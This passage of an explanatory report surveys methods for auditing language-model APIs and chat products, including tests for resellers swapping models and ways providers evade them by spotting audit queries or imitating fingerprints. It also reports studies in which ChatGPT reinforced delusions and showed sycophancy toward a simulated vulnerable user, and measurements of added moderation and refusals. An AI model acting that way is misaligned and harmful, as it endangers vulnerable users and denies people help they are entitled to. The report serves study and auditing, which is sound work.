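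The highest false alarm rate across 26 endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B was 6.9%. The researchers estimated power by mixing replies from real substitutes with replies from the local copy. When 10% of 200 requests were diverted, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type, with a median of 99%. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The MMD test, given the same allowance for honest configurations, never detected a 10% diversion.

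However, the test rarely detected the previous release of Qwen, served from its developer's own platform, in long replies. Its power was at most 7% even when that model answered a quarter of the requests. Another endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. The test also needs a good list of honest configurations. When the repetition and presence penalties were left out, the developer's own endpoint failed 27% of the short-reply audits. Mei and colleagues took the 26 endpoints to be honest based on their documentation, their advertised precision and a brief check that they obeyed the temperature setting, but nobody has confirmed which weights those endpoints run.

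### Evidence as a bet

The tests so far assume that the auditor fixes the number of requests in advance. An auditor who instead keeps checking the result and stops at the first alarm will raise far more false alarms, a problem that betting tests avoid.

The auditor can treat the test as an imaginary bet, starting with $1 and wagering on every reply that the provider is diverting 10% of its traffic. Each "37" multiplies the money by 3.9 (7.8% divided by 2%), and any other answer multiplies it by about 0.94 (92.2% divided by 98%). If the provider is honest, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 3.9 + 0.98 × 0.94, which is 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum. The auditor can therefore check the total after every reply and raise the alarm when it reaches $20, with a false-alarm rate of at most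 5%. If the provider really is diverting 10%, the alarm takes roughly 60 requests.

Bortolato (2026), in *Betting against the simulator*, extends the idea to cases where nobody knows the odds. For each request, the auditor also generates eight replies from a local copy. A scoring function T, which can improve during the audit, gives higher scores to replies that look more like the API's than the local copy's. The money is then multiplied by

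9 × T(API reply) / (sum of T over all nine replies)

If the API serves the same model in the same way, its reply is interchangeable with the other eight, so the multiplier averages 1 no matter how poor the scoring function is.

Bortolato tested this on a small Qwen model, sending either 30% of all requests or half of the requests for colours and numbers to a substitute. Scoring functions learned during the audit detected the switch after a median of 36 to 218 requests, depending on the substitute, with a false alarm rate of at most 5.3%. Choosing each prompt based on which had worked best so far cut the number of requests by up to 61%. In another trial, the API served the right model but made its most frequent answers more frequent, as lowering the temperature would. The learned scores flagged this after 78 to 130 requests. Bortolato counts that as a success, though a customer who cares only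 about the weights would consider it a false alarm.

| Test | Access needed | Cost | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples (MMD) | Text from the API and from a trusted reference | Under $1 per audit | Median 77.4% for full replacement by a quantised or watermarked copy; very weak under dilution | 5% if the reference has the same settings |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities and earlier readings | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing | Unknown in commercial use |
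| Scoring with a local copy (API-TAIL) | Text from the API and the model's weights | Under $0.16 and 2–8 processor minutes | Median 99% at 10% diversion, but near zero for one close relative | At most 6.9% on 26 endpoints |
| Betting | Text from the API and a local copy | Eight local replies per request | Alarm after 36–218 requests in the diversion trials | At most 5.3% |

### What audits of resellers found

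In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs. These services resell access to proprietary models in regions where the makers don't offer them, and don't document how they reach the models. The researchers found that 187 research papers had used 17 of these services, and they audited three of the services in depth. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to specially chosen questions with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a fingerprint match supports but doesn't prove a claim about which model is behind an endpoint, and that it doesn't establish intent.

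Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined ten commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They trained classifiers to recognise models by features such as the number of reasoning steps, the length of replies and the correctness of answers. The classifier for GPT-5 recognised 97% of replies from the official API. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 13% and 97% of replies, with three gateways below half. Because the team trained the classifiers only on official endpoints, honest differences in settings could explain a share of 89%, but it is hard to see how they could explain 13%. Eight of the ten gateways billed GPT-4o exactly at their published rates, while one overcharged by 7.6% and another by 62.8%.

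A reseller can also serve the right model but give it less reasoning than the customer paid for. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, check for this with a statistical test based on betting, which needs no reference model. They send the same puzzle twice, once at the paid reasoning level and once at a lower one. If the reseller treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be the better one. A long run of wins for the paid level is therefore evidence of honest service, and seven in a row are enough to certify it at the 5% level. The test works on only 20 of the 27 models they tried. On some of the others, including GPT-6 Astra, the lower level solved the puzzles just as well.

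In 89 audits of seven resellers, 69 earned a certificate. In nine of the failures, the reseller appeared to supply less reasoning than the customer had paid for. In the other 11, it appeared to supply more than the customer had asked for, which raises the bill when the reseller charges by the token. Six of the seven resellers failed at least once. These failures are weaker evidence than the certificates, since Gemini 3 Flash's advantage from extra reasoning varied between 7 and 26 percentage points over four dates, and an honest reseller could therefore fail on some dates.

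None of these studies sampled resellers at random, so their failure rates aren't estimates for the whole market. The first two also used the model makers' own APIs as the baseline, so their results don't show whether those APIs are consistent.

### How a provider can evade the tests

The simplest way for a provider to cheat is to recognise an audit and answer it with the model it claims to serve. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) trained a basic text classifier that spotted 98% of common audit questions and mistook 1% of ordinary requests for them. Betting tests that ask for random numbers and colours are vulnerable to this, as are fingerprint tests with fixed questions. A provider can also fine-tune a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one.

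A provider can easily block log-probability tracking by no longer returning the probabilities or by sending every request consisting of "x" to the genuine weights. In September 2025, requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter became subject to a minimum of 16 output tokens, which ruled out the one-token request there. Chauvin and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI meant to prevent audits.

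API-TAIL can use ordinary user requests, so a provider has little to distinguish its tests from normal traffic. It is weaker when the substitute is closely related to the advertised model, or when the provider diverts only a very small share of requests. When 5% of requests went to a substitute, a test with 200 requests detected it between 0% and 96% of the time, depending on the substitute.

A reseller can also switch models partway through a conversation. Tian studied one that sends the first four turns to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. Customers resend the whole history with every request, so later turns cost more, and in Tian's data the switch saved 52–61% of the bill. The substitute picks up the style of the earlier replies. A classifier's success in spotting the substitute fell from 97% to 72% for DeepSeek in place of Claude Sonnet, and from 87% to 54% for Claude Haiku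 in place of Sonnet.

Long conversations also cause the opposite error, rejecting a genuine model because its answers change after a long history. An MMD test with references from fresh conversations rejected the genuine model in 55–100% of trials for each of nine models. Tian addresses both problems by sending the same history to the official API four times per turn, at about the same time, and ranking the reseller's reply among the four official ones. After four turns, this caught 81% of substitutes with a 5.6% false alarm rate, at a cost of about $0.45 for Sonnet. The method requires official access, and many customers use resellers because they lack it.

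### Whether hardware could settle the matter

Cai and colleagues consider hardware attestation the most robust method. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can certify which code and weights it has loaded. NVIDIA's recent AI chips include one. In a trial with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one chip, using this environment reduced output by about 15% with one request at a time and by about 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how providers work. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

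This could establish which weights answered a request, even under dilution, if the customer checked the certificate for every connection against a published hash, a short code computed from the genuine weights. For a closed model, only the maker can supply that hash. A reseller could still change the prompt or lower the reasoning level on the way to the sealed server, unless the customer encrypted the request so that only that server could read it. The main obstacle is that providers have to install the system themselves, and those that divert traffic have the least reason to do so.

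## Running tests on the chat product itself

Chat products add memory, routing and filters, and a tester would learn nothing about these even by proving which weights answer an API request. To find out what customers see, testers have to type into the chat window that customers use. Public bodies do this as well as academics. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in November 2026 that its covert testers had used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans.

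A tester could instead build a copy of the product and test that through an API, which is faster and allows many more prompts. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) say auditors don't need a copy if they have the resources to test the real chatbot, and warn that a copy is unlikely to be faithful if the auditor doesn't know the system prompt. They consider the tutoring chatbot Khanmigo a good candidate for copying because its maker has named the underlying model and an auditor might be able to extract the prompt. ChatGPT is harder to copy, since adding approximate system prompts to the API still left many individual benchmark scores wrong.

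### Setting up the accounts

Testers should use the same kind of account as the people their claim is about. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues used ChatGPT without logging in for *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026). This ruled out personalisation from an account but limited them to GPT-5.3 Instant, the default model for logged-out visitors. Testing GPT-5.4 required a paid subscription. A tester who pays should open several new accounts on the same plan and divide the runs among them, in case one account gets unusual treatment.

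Each question normally needs its own conversation, because a model's answer can depend on what came before. ChatGPT has a Temporary Chat mode, which keeps a conversation out of the product's long-term memory. If a product has no such mode, testers sometimes delete each conversation after using it, but this doesn't reliably reset the account.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested memory in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika by giving each product invented personal details and later asking about them. The details were unusual enough that a correct answer had to come from the account's memory, not general knowledge. After deleting everything they could, the researchers still got some details out of all five products. The memory visible to users also contained about 20% fewer details than the products had stored. A new account is therefore better for testing than an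 old one with an empty memory page. Test prompts can also add to memory by accident. When pasted text contained cues such as "remember", Copilot stored 25% more personal details and Claude 15% more.

### Sending the questions and saving the answers

Copying and pasting by hand is very slow, but it works on almost any product and shows the tester exactly what a user would see. For *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to automate a browser on ChatGPT and Gemini but could not get their queries through, so they entered 200 prompts by hand.

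Automation makes larger samples possible. Encarnación and colleagues collected 2,406 chat replies in a week. Wang and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far, on nine benchmarks. They limited their software to 150 questions every three hours and paused it for two hours whenever a product showed a rate-limit warning. At that pace, a single account would need about six days without a break to ask one system all 1,458 of their questions five times. Automation may also breach the provider's terms of service.

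The methods that keep an automated test running can affect its results. Encarnación and colleagues sent their traffic through rotating proxies, which make requests appear to come from different places. Wang and colleagues sent all their requests from one network, because providers may route requests differently by location. Using a single network is the better control, but a provider can more easily notice and block it.

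How a tester saves a chat answer can change the result. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT displays a short preamble about its approach before the answer, and that the copy button leaves this preamble out. ChatGPT's replies averaged 451 words with the preamble and 380 without it, compared with 425 through the API. Either ChatGPT figure is defensible, but they support opposite claims about which route gives longer replies. A tester should save the whole displayed page and then decide what to count. Stripping out the formatting makes it easier to grade both routes in the same way, but it also removes headings and lists that readers see.

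Repeated runs show how much a system's answers vary even when the test stays the same. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, Encarnación and colleagues found that two API runs of the same question disagreed 4.3% of the time and two chat runs 8.2%, with web search off in both. An API run and a chat run disagreed 10.3% of the time. A tester who ran each route only once would have seen only the 10.3% and attributed all of it to the difference between API and chat.

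### Long conversations with a vulnerable user

Many harms develop over a conversation, so benchmarks of single questions cannot detect them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to someone who may be losing touch with reality. The researchers took fourteen opening messages from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, and had another language model, Kimi K2, play a trusting user for 20 turns. In one opening, the user has slept for two hours and finds it meaningful that lifts have twice stopped at the floor they were thinking of. The researchers ran each opening on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both in the chat product and through the API, which made 56 conversations. For the half in the chat product, research assistants pasted in 560 messages by hand.

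Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful and four protective behaviours, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The scores below are the average totals per turn.

| Behaviour | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, chat | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| – Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
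| – Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| – Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT-4o scored 1.7 times as high for harmful behaviour through the API as in chat. That gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. For ChatGPT-5, the chat product did slightly worse than the API, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The harmful scores differ by less than half a standard error. The protective scores differ by about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive at best with fourteen conversations on each side.

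The timing within conversations also mattered. ChatGPT-4o was much worse through the API at first, but by about turn 15 it reinforced delusions and escalated the conversation to the same degree in the API and the chat product. In the chat product, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall. ChatGPT-4o did so most around turn 4 and less often after that, while ChatGPT-5 did so increasingly often until near the end, so a five-turn test would have made ChatGPT-4o look better than the full conversations did.

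The ChatGPT-4o gap may exist because the chat product sometimes switched models. OpenAI had announced that it might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that it did this for API requests. If some chats used GPT-5, the "ChatGPT-4o" scores would fall between the two models' API scores, as they do. One assistant noted a chat that recommended professional help early on, then suddenly began to escalate at about turn seven. Either a change of model or drift within one model could produce that, and an outsider can't tell which happened.

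The researchers also compared their ChatGPT-5 API results from early October 2025 with SpiralBench's results from mid-August, using the same fourteen openings and GPT-5 as the grader. Harmful behaviour outweighed protective behaviour roughly tenfold in August, but protective behaviour was well ahead by October. The endpoint had kept the same name, but OpenAI points it at whichever snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the weights had probably changed. Results from ChatGPT-4o's endpoint barely changed over the same period. Anyone who tested the API in August and the chat product in October would have reported a very large gap between them, most of it probably due to the update.

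The study is small, and nobody has checked how closely the user simulated by Kimi K2 resembles real people in distress. The simulated user once claimed to be in an ambulance and then in hospital, but apparently kept chatting the whole time. The API requests also went through OpenRouter, a third-party gateway that the chat product doesn't use.

### Replies to sensitive statements

Lipphardt and colleagues tested whether chat products moderate replies more than APIs do. During one week of October 2025, they sent 100 statements about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive topics to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the chat product and once through the API. This produced 200 pairs of replies. Judges decided which reply in each pair was more moderated, for example because it added warnings or left information out. Two of the researchers judged the pairs together,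 and GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them separately. The researchers also tried to use Gemini as a judge, but its API blocked every attempt.

| Verdict (% of pairs) | Gemini: humans | Gemini: GPT-4o | Gemini: Claude | ChatGPT: humans | ChatGPT: GPT-4o | ChatGPT: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither moderated | 39 | 7 | 13 | 39 | 13 | 9 |
| API more moderated | 4 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 5 |
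| Chat more moderated | 6 | 18 | 42 | 3 | 18 | 78 |
| Both equally moderated | 51 | 66 | 39 | 57 | 56 | 8 |

The paper's summary says that 18% of web replies were moderated for both Gemini and ChatGPT, against 9% of Gemini's API replies and 13% of ChatGPT's. These percentages count only the replies that GPT-4o rated as more moderated than their counterpart. If pairs rated equally moderated are included, GPT-4o's ratings show moderation in 84% of Gemini's web replies and 75% of its API replies, and in 74% of ChatGPT's web replies and 69% of its API replies.

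These differences could also be due to chance. If neither route were stricter, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about one time in eight, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 13 nearly half the time. The human judges saw a difference in only ten Gemini pairs and four ChatGPT pairs. The evidence that chat products are stricter therefore comes almost entirely from Claude.

The researchers also used a small classifier that labelled each reply on its own. For ChatGPT, it labelled 86% of chat replies and 26% of API replies as moderated, while for Gemini it labelled 78% of chat replies and 89% of API replies as moderated. The combined figures, 82% for chat and 58% for the API, seem to support the main finding, but they don't show that Gemini's result went the other way. For each product, the classifier flagged more replies from the route with longer replies. ChatGPT's chat replies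 were about twice as long as its API replies, and Gemini's API replies were about a third longer than its chat replies. Longer replies have more room for caveats, so the classifier may partly have been measuring length.

A more basic problem with the design is that the API and chat conditions put the same preamble in different places. The preamble, which began every prompt, told the model that it was an expert at responding to statements. It was the system prompt in the API condition, but in the chat condition it was part of the user's message and came after the company's own system prompt. A model may give the same words different weight in those two positions. Putting the preamble in the user's message in both conditions would have fixed this without any downside.

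### How well graders agree

The judges in that study disagreed so often that their verdicts need a closer look. Simple percentage agreement is misleading, because two graders who both say "equally moderated" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

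The humans and GPT-4o agreed on 49% of the Gemini pairs. To find pₑ, multiply their rates for each verdict in the table and add the results:

0.39 × 0.07 + 0.04 × 0.09 + 0.06 × 0.18 + 0.51 × 0.66 ≈ 0.38

So chance alone would produce 38% agreement, and kappa is (0.49 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.18. For the humans and Claude on ChatGPT, agreement was 14% and kappa was 0.04. When the judges decided whether two Gemini replies were similar in content, the humans and GPT-4o agreed 80% of the time, but kappa was only 0.30 because chance alone would have produced agreement nearly three-quarters of the time. The two human judges reached their verdicts by discussion, so there is no way to know how often they would have agreed independently.

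Kirgis and colleagues had two people grade independently. Agreement between them, measured by kappa, was 0.73 for suggesting outside help, 0.48 for reinforcing delusions, 0.20 for sycophancy and 0.13 for harmful advice. Some of their results are therefore much more trustworthy than others. People apply the label for suggesting help consistently, which supports the fortyfold difference in how often ChatGPT-4o did so, but they agree too little about sycophancy to support claims about small differences in it.

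The researchers also tried GPT-5 as a judge. Across all behaviours, its kappa with the two human graders was 0.44 and 0.41, compared with 0.42 between the humans. The main results stayed the same whichever grader they used. That is a good argument for letting a model do most of the grading, but it doesn't make a label reliable when people disagree on how to apply it.

Random disagreement mostly averages out over hundreds of replies, but a bias that favours one route does not. An assistant who pastes messages into ChatGPT knows which product is replying, so at least some of the human grading was not blind. Removing the formatting, shuffling the transcripts and having someone else grade them would be better.

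LLM judges are even worse at predicting what a particular person wants. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four of them on a research assistant that tailors reports to its users. The judges received information about each user and some worked examples, then predicted whether that user would like a given output. The test set contained two liked outputs for every disliked one, so a judge that always answered "like" would have been right two-thirds of the time. None of the four did better than that. A model can probably check whether the shop's bot mentioned the returns deadline, but the shop should ask customers whether the reply satisfied them.

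### Health questions by three routes

Pu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by counting concrete features of replies. They took 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website and put each one to ChatGPT and the API three times, first with GPT-5.3 Instant and then with GPT-5.4 Thinking with web search on. In August 2026 they added ChatGPT Health, a version for health questions that can draw on medical records, though the researchers didn't connect any.

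| Average per reply | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT Health | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 268 | 377 | 373 | 425 | 451 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| List items per 100 words | 4.1 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Asks the user for more information | 54% | 76% | 91% | 77% | 52% |
| Says "I can't" or "I cannot" | 10% | 6% | 1% | 42% | 25% |
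| New clinical concepts | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.7 |

With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's replies were easier to read than the API's, contained more lists and asked more follow-up questions. With GPT-5.4, all three differences reversed. The researchers conclude that the effect of using ChatGPT instead of the API changes between model versions. They may be right, but their two comparisons also differ in reasoning and web search, either of which could have caused the reversal.

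The medical content differed much less. For each pair of replies, the researchers divided the number of clinical concepts that both mentioned by the number that either mentioned. With GPT-5.3, this overlap averaged 65% between replies from the same route and 62% between ChatGPT and API replies. The levels of care named, from self-care to calling an ambulance, did not differ significantly between routes in either version. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison only covered which levels the replies named. Two replies could both mention the emergency department, one as the first step and the other as a last resort.

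The researchers selected ChatGPT Health for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight questions were about someone else's health, and ordinary ChatGPT answered them. A tester who didn't check would have recorded those eight replies as ChatGPT Health's. The Health runs also took place more than three months after the others. OpenAI's notes list no update to GPT-5.3 Instant in between, but other parts of the product may have changed. The researchers also ran dozens of statistical tests without correcting for their number. The large differences in form would remain significant after a correction, but several of the smaller ones might not.

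### Accounts with a history

All of these comparisons kept accounts as blank as possible, but a regular user's account may hold months of conversations. To study personalisation, Wang, Ho and Koyejo paid 800 people, half of them ChatGPT users and half Gemini users, to log in, paste 13 prompts into new chats and copy the answers into a survey. They also sent the same prompts repeatedly to the matching models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the APIs.

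Users received more varied answers than the API gave on all nine requests for recommendations. When asked for companies that the user might like, the API suggested Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in the users' own accounts. Users also received more varied answers to two medical questions from MMLU, though the researchers had deliberately chosen benchmark questions whose answers were already inconsistent.

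Personalisation probably explains much of this, but the comparison can't show how much, because moving from the API to a user's account changes the system prompt and the rest of the product as well as the memory. To isolate personalisation, the same users would have to ask the same questions again with memory off.

Real users are also hard to recruit and supervise. Half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out, some because they didn't want to log in to a chatbot account. The researchers stopped at 13 prompts because longer surveys lost even more participants. They checked 50 of the links that participants submitted as proof, and only 32 led to the right conversation. Of those, 27 were in order, four contained earlier messages despite the instructions, and one had the wrong content.

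A cheaper approach is to simulate users by adding an old conversation or a short personal profile to each API request. Wang, Ho and Koyejo did this with ten simulated users on 514 MMLU questions. Gemini scored lower with each simulated user than in any run without one. But the simulated profiles tended to produce more varied recommendations than real accounts, so a tester would need some data from real users to set the right level of variation.

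Simulation through an API also bypasses the product's memory. Jarin and colleagues tested that memory by chatting from new accounts as two invented people. They then questioned each account with all memory on, with only the saved facts on, and after deleting everything. It took them about 400 hours to collect some 3,800 conversations. A tester could use the same design to see whether a customer's past complaints affect the refund advice they get. The tester would give two new accounts different histories, ask both the same question several times, and repeat with memory off.

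### Which differences recur

The most consistent finding is that replies to the same question differ more between the chat product and the API than between repeated runs through the same route. Encarnación and colleagues found this in the answers chosen, the wording and the explanations, and Pu and colleagues found it in the clinical concepts. The cited sources also differ between the two routes. ChatGPT tends to write more in the chat product than through the API. This held for GPT-5 and GPT-5.3, and for GPT-5.4 if the preamble is counted, while Gemini wrote more through the API.

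Most other differences are not consistent in direction. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, Wang and colleagues found that GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better in the chat product than through the API. Encarnación and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark and found the opposite, with 79.1% in chat and 81.9% through the API, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their scores were also about 10 points lower than Wang and colleagues' through the API and about 15 points lower in chat, which suggests that the two teams used quite different questions or prompts. One team also used Enterprise accounts, while the other tested the chat product logged out.

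Web search can also change whether the API or the chat product scores higher. On SafetyBench, the API led by 88.5% to 85.9% without search, but the chat product led by 84.4% to 80.6% with search on. The difference in harmful behaviour between the two ran in one direction for ChatGPT-4o and perhaps in the opposite direction for ChatGPT-5, and the evidence that chat products moderate more depends on which judge one trusts.

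So no fixed correction can turn an API score into a score for the chat product. Subtracting the average gap of 3.4 points that Wang and colleagues found would have made the estimate less accurate in several of these cases. A company that wants to make a claim about its help window has to test the help window itself, and test it again when the model behind it changes.

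## Testing search, retrieval and other multi-part systems

Testing a shop's bot through its help window shows what answers customers get, but not which part of the system caused a wrong one. Suppose a customer asks, "Can I still return a kettle I bought in March?" and the bot gives the wrong deadline. It may have answered without looking up the returns policy, found last year's version, or misread the right page. Each fault needs a different fix, so the shop has to find out which one occurred.

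### Following a question through the search stages

Many products use retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The process usually has six stages, although the model can search again if the first results are poor.

| Stage | What happens | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | The model or a separate program decides whether to search | The decision, and the tools on offer |
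| Write queries | The model turns the customer's message into search terms | Every query, in order |
| Fetch | A search engine returns pages | The full list with ranks, and the text of each page on that day |
| Select | Software picks the passages to show the model | The exact passages |
| Answer | The model writes a reply | The complete input, the settings, the snapshot and the reply |
| Cite | The model or the software attaches sources | Each link, and the sentence it is meant to support |

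Testers should save the text of cited pages as well as the links, because pages change and some are poor sources to begin with. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and a detection program classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. An AI-generated page isn't necessarily wrong, and detectors make mistakes, so reviewers need the saved text to check the page's accuracy and the detector's classification if the link stops working.

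The shop can log every stage it runs itself, and outsiders can sometimes see part of the process too. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data ChatGPT's website streams to the user's browser during a reply, including the search queries, the pages found and the pages chosen as references. For their paper, *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, they asked 80 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, 20 times each with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. They also collected smaller samples from two other versions.

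GPT-5.3 Instant averaged about one query per reply, found 19 pages and cited about six. GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged 12 queries over three rounds, found 74 pages and cited about eight. Neither GPT-5.3 Instant nor GPT-5.5 Instant ever searched for the user's exact words. When the question was in Chinese, both searched only in English in about two-thirds of runs. Someone who types a customer's question into a search engine to see what ChatGPT would have found is therefore running a different search from ChatGPT's.

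The stream was incomplete, with no queries for 261 of the 1,600 GPT-5.3 runs. In two sessions, ChatGPT switched to another model without notice, after 14 and 16 successful runs, so testers need to check the model's name for every reply.

### Predicting what ChatGPT cites

Jiang and colleagues checked whether methods easier than collecting thousands of browser streams would give the same sources. For each question, they gathered up to five pages of Google results and ran the matching OpenAI model 20 times through the API with web search on. They then compared the results of both methods with every page ChatGPT had cited in any of its 20 runs.

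Suppose ChatGPT cites 20 pages for a question and the API cites 10, of which four are also on ChatGPT's list. Precision is the share of the API's list that matches, 4 out of 10 or 40%. Recall is the share of ChatGPT's list that the API found, 4 out of 20 or 20%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 27% in the example. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a method can't get a good score by listing thousands of pages to raise its recall.

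These are the results for GPT-5.5 Instant, in percent. The researchers calculated each measure for every question and then averaged the scores, so the F1 column doesn't exactly match what you would calculate from the other two.

| Source of the prediction | Exact pages: precision | Recall | F1 | Websites: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google results | 4.1 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 12.5 | 22.8 | 14.8 |
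| All pages the API found | 7.1 | 22.5 | 10.3 | 17.1 | 38.1 | 22.4 |
| Pages the API cited | 23.3 | 13.0 | 15.2 | 40.5 | 23.9 | 27.7 |
| Google results plus all API pages | 5.7 | 26.2 | 9.0 | 12.8 | 48.7 | 19.5 |

Even together, Google and the API missed about three-quarters of the pages and half of the websites that ChatGPT cited. A company can't use the API to find out whether ChatGPT cites its returns policy.

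Some of the mismatch is probably chance, because ChatGPT's results also vary between runs. Of the pages that GPT-5.5 Instant found for a question, 44.5% appeared in only one of the 20 runs. Scoring half of the ChatGPT runs against the other half would give a fairer baseline than a perfect match. The API's recall is also lower because the researchers counted citations differently. For ChatGPT, they included supporting pages attached to a reference, even if users couldn't see them separately, but for the API they counted only direct citations.

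### When the model decides not to search

In a multi-part system, an early decision can change all the later steps. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked three free products 20 questions about mental health in English, and three of those questions in six other languages. They asked each question with and without the words "List your Sources." and repeated every version five times, for a total of 380 replies per product. They then sent the same prompts to one API model from each company.

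| System | Route | Citations per reply | Replies with no citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Product | 22.0 | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | API | 3.8 | 49.7% |
| Google AI Overview | Product | 10.3 | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | API | 11.5 | 9.7% |
| Perplexity | Product | 9.7 | 0.3% |
| Sonar | API | 12.9 | 0.0% |

GPT-5.4 mini could search in every request but did so in only 50.3% of them. When it didn't search, it still wrote a full answer, but without citations. When it did search, it gave about 7.6 citations per reply, compared with about 26 in the ChatGPT replies that had any. Across all replies, ChatGPT gave nearly six times as many citations, because it cited sources about 1.7 times as often and gave about 3.4 times as many citations when it did.

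The wording of the question strongly affected whether the model searched. GPT-5.4 mini searched for 12.1% of the plain questions and 88.4% of those that asked for sources, and its citations rose from 0.6 to 7.05 per reply. Citations rose mostly because the model searched more often, not because it cited more of what it read, and counting citations alone would not show the difference.

The comparison is much weaker evidence of what the ChatGPT product adds to a model. The researchers chose GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, partly because larger ones cost much more to run with search. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model answers logged-out users, so the gap could come from the model, the product or both. The average of 22.0 also depends on a few very long lists. In English, ChatGPT averaged 32 citations, but its median was only 10 to 12, about the same as the other two products. Leaving out one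 annotator's replies could move that average to anywhere between 24 and 39. Annotators also had instructions to rerun a question up to five times if a product gave no sources, whereas the researchers never retried an API request. If some of those reruns replaced empty replies, ChatGPT's figures are too high.

Reading the links revealed faults that counting them would miss. One question about anxiety medication returned Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise, alongside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic. This suggests a fault in the retrieval stage, where the software seems to have matched the spelling rather than the subject.

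### Changing one part at a time

Logs can show where a reply went wrong, but a swap test gives better evidence of the cause. The tester replaces or removes one component, leaves the rest unchanged and asks the same questions again. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke propose running this kind of test on a copy of a chatbot. The shop has an easier task because it can make an exact copy of the parts it owns.

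| Change to the shop's bot | Likely fault if the answers improve |
|---|---|
| Force a search for every question | The model was skipping searches that it needed |
| Use search queries written by a person | The model was writing poor queries |
| Give the model the correct policy page by hand | The search or the selection of passages was failing |
| Give the same passages to another model | The original model was misreading them |
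| Switch off the output filter in a test copy | The filter was blocking or changing good answers |

The tester should run each version several times. Even then, changing one part at a time can mislead when two parts affect each other. Suppose a shop's bot gets 80 out of 100 questions right. A new system prompt alone raises the score to 84 and a new search tool alone raises it to 85, but using both lowers it to 78. The prompt might tell the model to quote the whole policy, while the new tool returns only short extracts. The shop would have to test all four combinations to notice the conflict. With ten components in two versions each, there are 1,024 combinations, so in practice testers have to test only the pairs that seem most likely to conflict.

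### Why the scores of the stages don't simply multiply

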